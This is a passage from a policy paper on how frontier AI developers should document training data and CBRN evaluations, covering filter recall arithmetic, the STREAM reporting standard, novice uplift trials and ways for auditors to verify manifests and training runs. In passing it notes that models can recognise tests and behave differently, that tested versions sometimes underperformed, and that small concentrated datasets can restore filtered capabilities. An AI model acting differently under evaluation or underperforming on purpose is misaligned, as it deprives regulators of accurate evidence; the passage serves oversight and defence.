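| Supplier and original source | Bought from a data broker, produced by two universities |
| Dates | Collected 2024 to 2026, obtained 20 May 2026, first used 2 June 2026 |
| Sensitivity | BDL-2, with 4% of records at BDL-3 |
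| Amount | 40 million tokens obtained, 31 million used |
| Stage and repetition | Post-training, three passes |
| Processing | Duplicates and BDL-3 records removed with filter version 7 |
| Model versions | The version for approved scientists only |
| Known gaps | The broker cannot trace 6% of the records |

Most datasets would need only a line or two. A developer might use thousands of them, and a full entry for each collection of recipes or football reports would waste time. The law should require a full entry, regardless of size, for any dataset at or above a given Biosecurity Data Level, for any technical material on chemical, radiological or nuclear subjects from a non-public source, and for any dataset in which the developer's filters flag more than a set amount of hazardous text.

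Several kinds of data need fields of their own.

**Licensed and private scientific data.** The developer should name the dataset and its supplier even when the contract is confidential, since the regulator can keep both names secret. These datasets deserve priority because they may contain measurements that no web crawl would find.

**Synthetic data.** The developer should record the exact version of the model that produced the data, what it was instructed to produce, whether its safeguards were active, and how the developer filtered the output. If the developer has a record for that model, a reference to it would let investigators trace the synthetic data back through the model's own training data. The manifest should also cover rewriting, because the EU template excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich" data, and a developer could argue that it therefore need not report a model that rewrote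 scientific papers in simpler language.

For material written by hired experts, a regulator needs the experts' fields, the kinds of task they wrote, and the amount of material, but not their names. Experts may write down practical knowledge they have never published, and even a small amount could matter a great deal. The GPT-6 Astra summary mentions "experienced professionals" who created data on "real-world knowledge work". That description could cover both accountants and virologists.

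The record should include all **post-training datasets**, whatever their size, and the tasks and scoring rules used in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. A set of laboratory-planning tasks can build a skill even if the tasks contain very little text.

The developer should list the topics, websites and datasets it excluded from training, when each exclusion rule took effect, and any later exceptions, such as one for a drug-discovery version of the model.

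Each record should also cover one specific model version. OpenAI's summary applies to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", although the data collection it describes ended no later than 6 August 2026. When a developer trains a model on additional data, the EU requires updates every six months, or sooner after a significant change. Six months is a long wait if the new data are sensitive.

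### How much detail to require

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* sets out three levels of detail about training data that developers could give to outside testers:

| Level | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Excluded topics and sources, dual-use topics included, the model's intended behaviour, and the subjects covered in fine-tuning and safety training |
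| Substantial | The share of the data that is dual-use, how much of it got past the filters, and how common it is in each language and modality |
| Comprehensive | A numerical breakdown of the data, the full methods for selecting data and producing synthetic data, and controlled searches of the datasets |

The GPT-6 Astra summary does not reach even the minimal level, because it lists neither excluded nor dual-use topics. The EU form does not require developers to list them either. The comprehensive level would let a tester search the data without receiving a copy, but it would also expose more of the developer's methods.

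The scale was written for testers who visit briefly and omits the dataset versions and dates that a regulator's permanent file would need. With those added, the substantial level is a sensible routine requirement for CBRN purposes. The regulator could demand comprehensive detail when a test result is surprising or a model has been trained on listed data. The paper similarly suggests its fullest level of access for models with step-changes in capability.

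The record should break down filtering results by language. A filter built from English search terms may miss the same facts in Russian or Chinese, and an average across all languages would not show this.

### Why the filter's recall matters

A filter's recall is the share of hazardous material that it removes. The amount of hazardous material left behind is the total amount of data times the hazardous share times the share the filter misses.

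Suppose a developer starts with 20 trillion tokens, of which 0.01%, or 2 billion, are hazardous. A filter with 95% recall removes 1.9 billion of them and leaves 100 million. With 80% recall, 400 million would remain, and with 99% recall, 20 million. The developer could truthfully write "we filtered hazardous data" in all three cases, so the statement means little without the recall figure.

Recall is also incomplete on its own, since a developer could reach 100% by deleting everything. The record therefore needs the false-positive rate, the share of harmless material that the filter wrongly removes. If that rate were 1% in this example, the developer would lose about 200 billion harmless tokens, roughly 100 times the amount of hazardous text the filter caught. Such losses give developers a commercial reason to loosen a filter, which would probably lower recall.

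The remaining 100 million tokens are about a third of the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used in their fine-tuning attacks. The amounts are close enough to justify asking what was left, but the comparison is only rough:

- The attackers used concentrated biology text after pretraining had finished. In the example, the leftover text would be scattered through the whole dataset, at about one token in every 200,000.
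- The missed text is not a random sample. It might consist of passing mentions that teach the model little, or of unusually worded technical material that the filter failed to recognise.
- A frontier model is much larger than the models in the experiment and might learn more from fewer examples.
- The definition of "hazardous" affects both numbers. The strictest filter in the experiment discarded 8.4% of pretraining documents, far more than the 0.01% assumed here.

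Recall is hard to measure when hazardous text is rare. If one document in 10,000 is hazardous, a random sample of 100,000 contains only about ten. A filter could catch all ten and still have a true recall as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the filter caught 285 of 300 hazardous documents, the plausible range would narrow to about 92% to 97%, but reviewers would have to read around 3 million randomly chosen documents to find that many.

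Developers will usually search for hazardous documents to test the filter on. If they search with the same terms the filter uses, they will mostly find documents that it catches, and its recall will look too high. The record should state how the developer found the test documents, how many there were, who labelled them and what counted as hazardous. It should also give separate results for the main subjects and languages.

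### When the developer does not know

Developers reuse text that someone assembled years ago and barely documented. OpenAI says its own crawling for GPT-6 Astra ran from approximately March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015, so someone else presumably collected the earliest material. For models released before August 2025, the EU lets developers omit information that is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, provided they state and justify the gaps.

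A safety law could allow similar gaps for old datasets but require the developer to scan them with its current filters, since a developer can check what a text contains without knowing where it came from.

**Duplicates.** The same paper may appear on a journal's website, in a university archive and in Common Crawl, so removing it from one source leaves the other copies in place. A developer that deletes duplicates may also delete the record of where they came from, which can make the remaining copy look as if it had only one source. The manifest should keep every known source and give the amount of data before and after duplicates were removed. The EU template, by contrast, generally lets a developer report a dataset under only one category even if it fits several.

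A broker that sells training data may combine datasets from dozens of suppliers and treat their names as confidential. The developer can write contracts that require the broker to disclose the original sources, at least for scientific data, but it has less influence over past purchases. For those, it should name the broker, describe what it asked and record what the broker could not answer. If a broker refuses to identify the source of data at the higher Biosecurity Data Levels, the simplest rule would be to bar the developer from using that data.

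**Synthetic text of unclear origin.** Developers know which models they used to generate training data, but they usually don't know which model wrote an unlabelled article that their crawler collected. AI-text detectors help somewhat, but their results are estimates. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* used a detector to argue that an AI had written Anthropic's AB 2013 disclosure, and that argument depends on the detector maker's accuracy claims. Even when a detector correctly flags text as AI-written, it may not identify the model.

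The record should therefore separate the two kinds of synthetic data. For data that the developer produced or commissioned, it should state the exact model and version used. For AI-written text found on the web, the collection dates and an estimate of the amount would be enough, unless the text came from a site known to publish a particular model's outputs.

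## What a CBRN evaluation record should contain

Laws that require developers to disclose CBRN evaluation results rarely define a "result". A developer could report only a percentage, and a regulator would not know what the test measured, which version of the model was tested or whether its safeguards were on. The record should include these facts and others that depend on the kind of test.

### Five kinds of test

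The cheapest kind of evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Developers can track change by running the same benchmark on every new model. But a good score does not show that a person could use the answers in a laboratory, and a benchmark becomes less informative once all the leading models do well. Experts averaged about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which includes questions about images. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, according to Anthropic's system card dated 1 September 2026. Because that score is already so far above the expert average, a gain of a few more points would mean little.

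In expert red-teaming, specialists work through a dangerous scenario with the model and judge how much it helped. They can notice problems that no answer key would cover. The specialists who tested Mythos 5.1 found its first plans too optimistic. The model readily revised them when challenged, so its errors tended to remain when the user did not know enough to object. But ratings are subjective and panels are small. Two chemistry experts thought the model was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. A record should list each rating, because an average would hide a disagreement this large.

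Agent tasks give the model tools, such as a computer and scientific software, and a long piece of work to complete. In one of Anthropic's tasks, the model analyses measurements of RNA sequences and designs new ones, and its scores can be compared with those of 57 people from the top of the field's US job market. The result depends heavily on the resources allowed. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do. A design that passes a computer check may still fail in a laboratory. Anthropic plans to retire one of its automated biology tests and doubts that high scores on it mean the designs would work.

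Controlled trials with human participants measure uplift directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model. They take months, so the models tested are often out of date by the time the results appear.

Tests of safeguards measure how often filters block dangerous requests, how often they wrongly block harmless ones and how much effort it takes to get round them. They do not measure the knowledge the model contains. A strong result is reassuring for an online service but of little value for a model whose weights anyone can download.

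### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of laboratory uplift. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models, without their usual safety classifiers, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All participants first had four hours of training in using language models.

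Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. Staff gave them goals but no instructions. Assessors did not know which group had produced the samples.

The preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap, just short of statistical significance, was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, this gap was wider and statistically significant, but those who stayed to the end may have differed between the groups.

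A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further before failing. The team tracked 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference does not settle whether the models helped. A developer that ran this trial could truthfully report either that its model made no significant difference or that users of the model were ahead at nearly every step. A disclosure rule should therefore require the measure chosen in advance, the raw counts for each group and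 the range of effects that the data cannot exclude.

Participants' experience suggests why the models' strong benchmark scores did not translate into better lab results. The models often gave wrong technical details, which novices would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Between the second week and the last, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped them.

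The results could overstate or understate the risk. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some tasks, so even complete success would not have shown that a novice could make a weapon. But models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and the team warns against treating its results as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, although the funders had no authority over the design.

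A second study from February 2026 found much more uplift on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The two studies are compatible if the main obstacle for novices is carrying out the work by hand. However, they also used different tasks and people, so the gap between their results does not measure how hard laboratory work is.

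Anthropic's exercises with newer models are less rigorous as measures of uplift. For Mythos 5.1, five teams that each included a biologist planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes results from a similar exercise with Mythos 5.2, in which graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. In both exercises, people guessed how the work would have gone without the model, whereas a controlled trial would have measured this by having a second group work without it.

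### The six parts of the STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out the most detailed standard for reporting these tests. It has 28 criteria in six parts, and a developer can meet each criterion fully, partly or not at all. The team consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard applies to chemical and biological benchmarks, so trials and red-teaming need further criteria. It covers only the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a poor test, as long as readers had enough information to see that it was poor.

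**Threat relevance.** The developer must state who the imagined attacker is, what ability the test measures and why that ability matters. This prevents a reader from taking a result about one danger as evidence about another. The developer must also state which scores would count as strong evidence that the ability is present or absent. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the ability, but passing the same test is only weak evidence that the model has it.

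**Test construction and grading.** A model can do well on some tests without the relevant knowledge, for example by picking the longest answer, as *Deep Ignorance* showed. STREAM requires developers to report the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key and how it was checked. If people graded the answers, the report should state their qualifications and how often they agreed. If an AI model graded them, the developer should compare its grades with human ones, because models can give higher grades to answers from models in their own family.

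Small changes to a test can also alter the results. Anthropic updated its version of the VCT. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic reasonably does not consider these differences meaningful, but a regulator comparing scores across the two versions could have misjudged which model was stronger.

**Elicitation.** This part of the record guards against underestimating a model. Better prompts, more time and access to tools can make a model perform about as well as a much larger one. The developer must state the model version, the safeguards, the tools, and the limits on time and computing. "We used custom fine-tuning" is too vague, because the effect of fine-tuning depends on the data and method.

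A developer should report the average score, a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs, so that readers don't mistake luck for a real difference. McCaslin and colleagues also recommend reporting the highest score, since a single dangerous answer may matter more than a harmless average. Reporting results under other conditions, such as with extra tools, makes it harder for a developer to publish only the most flattering run.

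A score of 60% means little without a baseline, usually the performance of human experts. The report should state how many experts took part, their fields and pay, and the time and resources they had. Rushed or poorly motivated experts would score too low, making the model look more dangerous than it is. If there is no human comparison, the developer must explain why and offer another reference point. Comparing each model only with the one before it is risky because small increases can add up to a dangerous level without any single one looking alarming.

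**Interpretation.** The developer must explain what it concludes from the results and what evidence would have changed that conclusion. It should preferably register what would change its conclusion before testing, so that it can't move the threshold after seeing the score. STREAM also requires a forecast of how much the model might improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if the developer will release the weights. Finally, the developer must report how much time the safety team had to consider the results before release, and any serious disagreement about them.

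All of this must appear in one document, because an official should not have to piece together a test from several sources. A developer that leaves the human baseline in a separate academic paper gets no credit for it. The developer can omit hazardous details from the public version and obtain an attestation from an independent party that has seen them.

### Reading a score of 44%

Suppose a model answers 44 of 100 biology questions correctly, and human experts average 40%. The 95% interval for the model's score runs from about 34% to 54%, so the result does not establish whether the model performs better or worse than the experts.

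With 400 questions and the same score, the interval would narrow to about 39% to 49%, which still includes 40%. Excluding 40% would take about 600 questions. Running the same 100 questions ten times would not have the same effect as adding questions, because it averages out variation in the model's answers but does not reduce the uncertainty about whether those questions represent the subject.

The experts' average is uncertain too. If it came from ten people whose scores typically differed from the average by 10 points, it could be off by about seven points either way. In that case, adding more questions would not be enough to show whether a four-point gap was real.

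The interpretation changes if the safeguards were on. Suppose the model refused 20 of the 100 questions and the developer marked each refusal as wrong. The model got 44 right out of the 80 it attempted, or 55%, with an interval of about 44% to 66%. On that basis, the model appears to have outperformed the experts rather than tied with them. The exact figure is uncertain because the refused questions may have been harder than the rest. If the model had attempted all 100, it would have scored between 44% and 64%.

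The record should include results both with and without safeguards. A score obtained with safeguards on indicates what an ordinary user would get from the product, but it is a poor guide to what someone could get by removing them. Counting refusals does not fully solve this problem, because a model may also give vague or incomplete answers. Removing the safeguards does not always reveal more ability, either. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because removing them had damaged the model.

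An entry for this invented model might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | Laboratory troubleshooting benchmark, version 2.1, 100 questions drawn at random from 400 |
| Threat addressed | A novice trying to make a known biological agent |
| Model and data record | Release candidate of 3 November, data manifest 17 |
| Tools and limits | Web search, 16,000 tokens per answer |
| Grading | Multiple choice, with a key checked by two outside virologists |
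| With safeguards | 44 right, 20 refused, 95% interval 34% to 54% |
| Without safeguards | 57 right, none refused, 95% interval 47% to 67% |
| Human comparison | Ten virologists averaged 40%, with eight hours and internet access |
| Questions found in training data | Three, all answered correctly; 56% without safeguards when they are left out |
| Rule set before testing | If the interval without safeguards is entirely above 40%, run a trial with human participants |
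| Conclusion | Trial required before release |

The developer needs a searchable record of the model's training data to complete the entry on training data. A regulator can also use the data manifest number to check whether the developer has trained the model on more biology data since the evaluation, in which case the result may no longer apply.

### Anthropic's reports in autumn 2026

The Mythos 5.1 system card, an example of a detailed public report, uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to make novel weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1, as a precaution, and concluded that it had not crossed CB-2.

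The table sorts the card's contents by STREAM's six parts. It is only a rough guide because STREAM covers benchmarks and much of the card concerns red-teaming.

| Part | What Anthropic disclosed | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which threshold each test relates to, and the score it considers notable | Sample questions from the virology benchmark |
| Construction and grading | The experts' rating scales, and who developed the main tests | The number of virology questions; the card refers to descriptions in earlier cards |
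| Elicitation | Use of a version without safeguards, and time and computing limits for the newer tasks | How much that version differed from the released model, in figures |
| Performance | Average scores, with intervals for two tests, and eight attempts at each of the newer tasks | Exact scores in the text for the RNA task |
| Baselines | The experts' average on the virology benchmark, and 57 people for the RNA task | How many experts took the virology benchmark |
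| Interpretation | A conclusion on each threshold, with reasons and doubts | What results would have put the model over CB-2 |

The description of model versions is confusing. According to the summary, Anthropic ran all the evaluations on the final version, but according to the detailed account, red-teaming and several automated scores came from an earlier version without safeguards, because the final one tended to refuse. The earlier version also sometimes refused or underperformed. Anthropic suspects that some weaknesses were more pronounced in it than in the released model, and admits that this modestly reduces its confidence. Requiring developers to record the model version for each test would prevent this confusion.

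The missing CB-2 criterion is more serious. Mythos 5.1 exceeded most of the scores Anthropic had called notable, including the first of two marks on the RNA task, where it beat at least three quarters of the human participants. Anthropic still judged the model to be below CB-2, mainly because experts found that it rarely had new ideas and showed poor strategic judgement. The outside review agreed but noted that this conclusion may have depended on fewer than ten experts. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the Mythos 5.2 card in November. He accepted the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

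The record should quote the version of the threshold that applied, because thresholds can change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so "below CB-2" may mean different things in two reports.

GovAI found that companies' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Even tests with the same name may differ. For its 2025 report on o3, OpenAI used a published set of laboratory questions but replaced the multiple-choice format with open answers to make the test harder and more realistic. That was probably an improvement, but OpenAI's score can't be compared with another company's score on the original test. A regulator that wants to rank developers would have to specify the test, the settings and the answer format.

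### Radiological and nuclear tests

Anthropic's public reports contain very little about radiological and nuclear risks. An earlier system card had one short entry on them and about 12 pages on biology. The table of contents of the Claude Mythos Preview card has headings for chemical and biological evaluations but not for radiological or nuclear ones, and the Mythos 5.1 card defines weapons thresholds only for chemistry and biology.

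Classification probably explains part of the gap on nuclear tests. Tests of knowledge reveal less about radiological weapons, which depend mainly on access to material. A developer may also have decided that these tests were not worth running, and the public cannot tell whether a test was kept secret or never run.

A law that uses the term "CBRN" should require a separate entry for each of the four kinds of weapon. For radiological and nuclear risks, the public entry could be limited to whether anyone ran a test, the test date, the model version tested and the agency that holds the result. A developer that ran no test should have to explain why.

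### GovAI's proposals for the EU

In October 2026 GovAI published nine recommendations on how developers should assess and report biological risks under the EU AI Act. They respond to the discretion that the Act and its Code of Practice leave to companies. Besides the lack of comparable evaluations and the uneven testing of special-access versions, GovAI found that regulators have little insight into how companies respond when a new biological risk comes to light. It gives priority to five measures:

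- evaluate the biological risks of versions for trusted users
- set up processes for monitoring models after release, escalating concerns and reporting incidents
- report how well safeguards work and how well they resist attempts to bypass them
- link each capability threshold to a named response
- report biological uplift in a standard format.

A standard format matters because the same uplift can look large or small depending on whether it is reported as a ratio or a percentage-point change. A rise in success from 1% to 4% and a rise from 20% to 80% are both fourfold, but the first is 3 percentage points and the second is 60. In the laboratory trial, models raised success at growing cells by 13.5 percentage points, or a factor of about 1.25. A developer could report whichever figure made the result look more alarming or more reassuring. A standard form should require the number of people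 in each group, their experience, the tools they had and how many succeeded, so that readers can calculate both figures.

Requiring developers to name the safeguard or delay that each threshold triggers would address the complaint about CB-2, because a regulator could then check whether they carried it out.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June, makes more specific proposals about safeguards. It recommends shared benchmarks with separate results for each category of biological risk, reporting the rate at which filters block harmless questions, and assessing each major way of offering a model separately. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 show why separate assessments are necessary. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they share an underlying model, but Fable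 has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is available to organisations that apply and are approved. One record of the model's abilities could cover both products, but each needs its own record of safeguards.

Some of the October recommendations depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code. Until then, developers can adopt the format voluntarily, but the least cooperative company will limit the quality of the comparison.

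### Would mandatory reporting discourage hard tests?

A developer that must report its results has a reason to avoid tests that might produce alarming ones. It could choose easier questions, give the model less time or skip human trials. A rule that covers only the tests a company chooses to run, like the interim duty in Executive Order 14110, makes this worse because the company with the most thorough programme has the most to disclose.

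The incentive is real, but it may not always be decisive. Anthropic published scores above the marks it had set for Mythos 5.1 while California's SB 53 was in force. However, it had already treated earlier models as having crossed CB-1 and had the matching safeguards in place, so those scores had few consequences for it. A result that forced a company to delay a profitable release would test the objection better, but the Mythos 5.1 card does not contain one.

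The usual reply is that the law can prescribe a minimum set of tests. Companies could not then avoid bad results by skipping those tests, and their scores would be comparable. Regulators have begun to pay for such tests. The AI Office chose SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation in a consortium led by FAR.AI, to develop biological threat evaluations in support of the AI Act (SecureBio, 2026). SecureBio had already won a similar contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

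The pool of experts is small. GovAI belongs to the same consortium, and SecureBio staff helped write STREAM and build some of the tests Anthropic uses. Luca Righetti worked on STREAM, the novice trial and GovAI's June report. This overlap does not make their proposals wrong, but a regulator should seek advice from people who have no part in designing or selling the tests.

A prescribed set also has weaknesses. Developers may train their models on similar questions, and within a year models may score too high for the set to be useful, as seems to have happened with the VCT. Developers might also do no more than the required minimum. Officials could reduce these problems by keeping some questions unpublished, replacing part of the set regularly and setting minimum levels of computing power and tool access that developers must give the model.

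The set should also be practical to run, since no regulator could reasonably demand an eight-week laboratory trial for every model update. Anthropic may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. A law could require benchmarks and agent tasks for every covered model, and reserve human trials for models that do much better than their predecessors or score close to a threshold.

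Additional tests need different treatment from required ones, so a developer could report exploratory results to the regulator in confidence, without a penalty for a high score. Developers would face penalties for omitting a required test or concealing a serious finding. Some companies would still avoid difficult research, but this would no longer let them escape scrutiny, because they would still have to run the required tests.

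## How to check that the records are true and complete

A developer supplies nearly all the facts in its data and evaluation records, so a regulator needs ways to check them. Outsiders can verify much of what a developer includes, but finding what it left out is harder, and nobody has yet shown how to do that for a frontier model's training data.

### How a record can mislead

A data manifest can omit a dataset or describe it wrongly, for example by listing virology papers as general science. Either can happen by accident. Different teams may handle pretraining and post-training, and an engineer who adds a small dataset a week before release may forget to record it.

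Developers have more discretion over evaluation records than over training-data records. A developer can test an early or weaker version of a model and report the score under the final product's name. It can also use poor prompts, withhold tools or stop the test early, so that the score understates what a determined user could get the model to do. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

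A developer may also decide which result to report after seeing them all. Suppose a model's true score on a biology test is 50%, and individual runs typically vary by five points either way. A developer that runs the test ten times and reports only the lowest score will report about 42% on average. An auditor who checked only that run would find nothing wrong, because the run was genuine.

### Committing to a manifest

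Before checking a manifest, an auditor has to make sure that the developer cannot change it. A cryptographic hash makes this possible. It is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file and that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. The procedure could work like this:

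1. Before training, the developer calculates a hash for every document together with its label, which gives the source, subject and filtering decision.
2. Software combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
3. The developer publishes the root or lodges it with the regulator. The root does not reveal the documents, but a later change to any of them would produce a different root.
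4. The auditor chooses documents at random. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking training runs, uses random numbers that do not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a public ledger, so the developer cannot prepare for the choice.
5. The developer hands over the chosen documents, their labels and the other hashes needed to recalculate the root. With 20 billion documents, that takes about 35 hashes for each one.
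6. The auditor confirms that the root matches, then reads each document and decides whether its label is right.

If 0.1% of the entries in a manifest have the wrong label, the chance that 3,000 random entries are all right is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. An auditor who checks 3,000 entries therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The size of the manifest hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. For other error rates, the auditor can find the sample size that gives about the same chance by dividing three by the rate.

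But 0.1% of a frontier model's training data is a lot of text. If the 20 billion documents average 1,000 tokens each, 0.1% of them contain 20 billion tokens. That is about 65 times the 305 million tokens of biology text that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. An auditor would have to check about 200,000 documents to have a 95% chance of noticing 305 million mislabelled tokens. Specialists could not read that many, but software could do a first reading.

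Auditors are more likely to find mislabeled dangerous documents if they sample from the riskiest material. Suppose a collection of 10 million scientific documents contains ten dangerous ones with false labels. A random sample of 3,000 would have about a 0.3% chance of including at least one of them. If a classifier first narrowed the collection to 20,000 suspicious documents, including all ten, a random sample of 3,000 would have about an 80% chance. The auditor should use its own classifier, because the developer's filter may already have missed the same documents.

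### Why sampling cannot find missing data

Random checks only test entries on the list, so they cannot detect training data that the developer left off it. If a developer also trained its model on 300 million tokens of unlisted virology text, an auditor could check all 20 billion listed documents and find that every one matched its hash and label. The commitment shows that the list has not changed, but not that the developer used the listed data and nothing else.

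An auditor can check traditional software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the result. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that nobody can reproduce a trained model bit for bit, so a hash of the finished model cannot show whether the claimed process produced it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements that tie dataset versions, training code and settings to one exact model file. This would stop a developer from later attaching a clean data record to a different model, but not from signing a false statement.

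Ordinary audit methods may help more. An auditor can compare the manifest with suppliers' invoices, storage logs and interviews with engineers. The auditor can also check whether the listed data account for the computing power used, which might expose a very large hidden dataset. But adding 300 million tokens to 20 trillion would raise the total by only 0.0015%, too little for this check to detect.

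### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced "proof-of-training-data", a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular model. The developer hands over a training transcript, which contains the data in the order used, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

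The developer must derive the model's random starting weights and the order of the data from hashes of the dataset. Altering a single document would change both, so the developer cannot easily invent a different dataset afterwards that would have produced the same model.

The verifier then tests whether the model was trained on the data when the developer says it was. A model is better at predicting text it has just been trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the developer claims to have used certain documents between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should predict them unusually well. If a segment of training looks suspicious, the verifier can repeat it and check whether the result is close to the developer's next checkpoint.

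Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Sampling 1% of the data let them detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used in a segment. Their new tests used about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any repeated segments.

Undeclared additions were much harder to catch. A verifier cannot test whether a model remembers documents that the verifier does not know about. Repeating a segment of the training run did expose extra data, but only if the verifier chose the right segment. Suppose the run has 1,000 segments and the developer added extra data to five of them. Repeating ten randomly chosen segments would use 1% of the training compute and catch the developer only about 5% of the time. An unusually large change in the weights can show the verifier where to look, but a developer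 could hide that change by leaving out some of the declared data.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. This is a serious weakness for CBRN purposes because a small, concentrated dataset can restore a capability that filtering had removed. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where developers cannot list the training data in advance.

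### What the newer methods can do, and their cost

Later schemes keep the idea of committing first and repeating random segments afterwards. In *OVIG* (2026), a company that trains a model for a customer commits to its checkpoints, and a committee then repeats randomly chosen segments of the training. The company is paid only if every segment passes.

Liu and Sharma (2026) made more progress on undeclared data in *Training Witnesses*. Their system records hashes of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights at every training update, then repeats a random 1% of updates. It almost always detected data that had been added, removed or swapped in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. The finished model must also match a fingerprint in the record, so secret fine-tuning afterwards should show up. The system made training a model with 2 billion parameters take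 up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory.

However, the practical version relies on disguised software running on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate it. That assumption is very doubtful for a frontier developer, which has the necessary skill and controls the hardware. The 2-billion-parameter test also used just two chips, while frontier runs use tens or hundreds of thousands. The results are promising, but they do not show what the system would cost at that scale.

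A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computer carried out a stated calculation correctly, without revealing the calculation's private inputs. It would not depend on tamper-resistant software, but it is very expensive to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to an entire $100 million training run, the proof would cost around $100 billion.

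*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a cheaper design. The developer would commit to its calculations as training proceeded and prove only the parts an auditor selected. For a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the paper estimates that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run, not including the cost of producing the proofs. Most of the extra cost would come from making the chips give exactly the same result each time they repeat a calculation.

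Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 unsolved problems. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Both are important in current frontier development, so even a successful first version would leave much of it uncovered.

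Another approach is to monitor what enters the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record hashes of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, even at sites with 100,000 chips or more. A separate secure facility could then compare that traffic with the developer's declarations. The design leaves out physical monitoring, so it would miss data carried in on a hard drive. It would also miss synthetic data from a model running in the same building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers devices that would attach to the chips and log random samples of their data, but warns that some would be very difficult to install.

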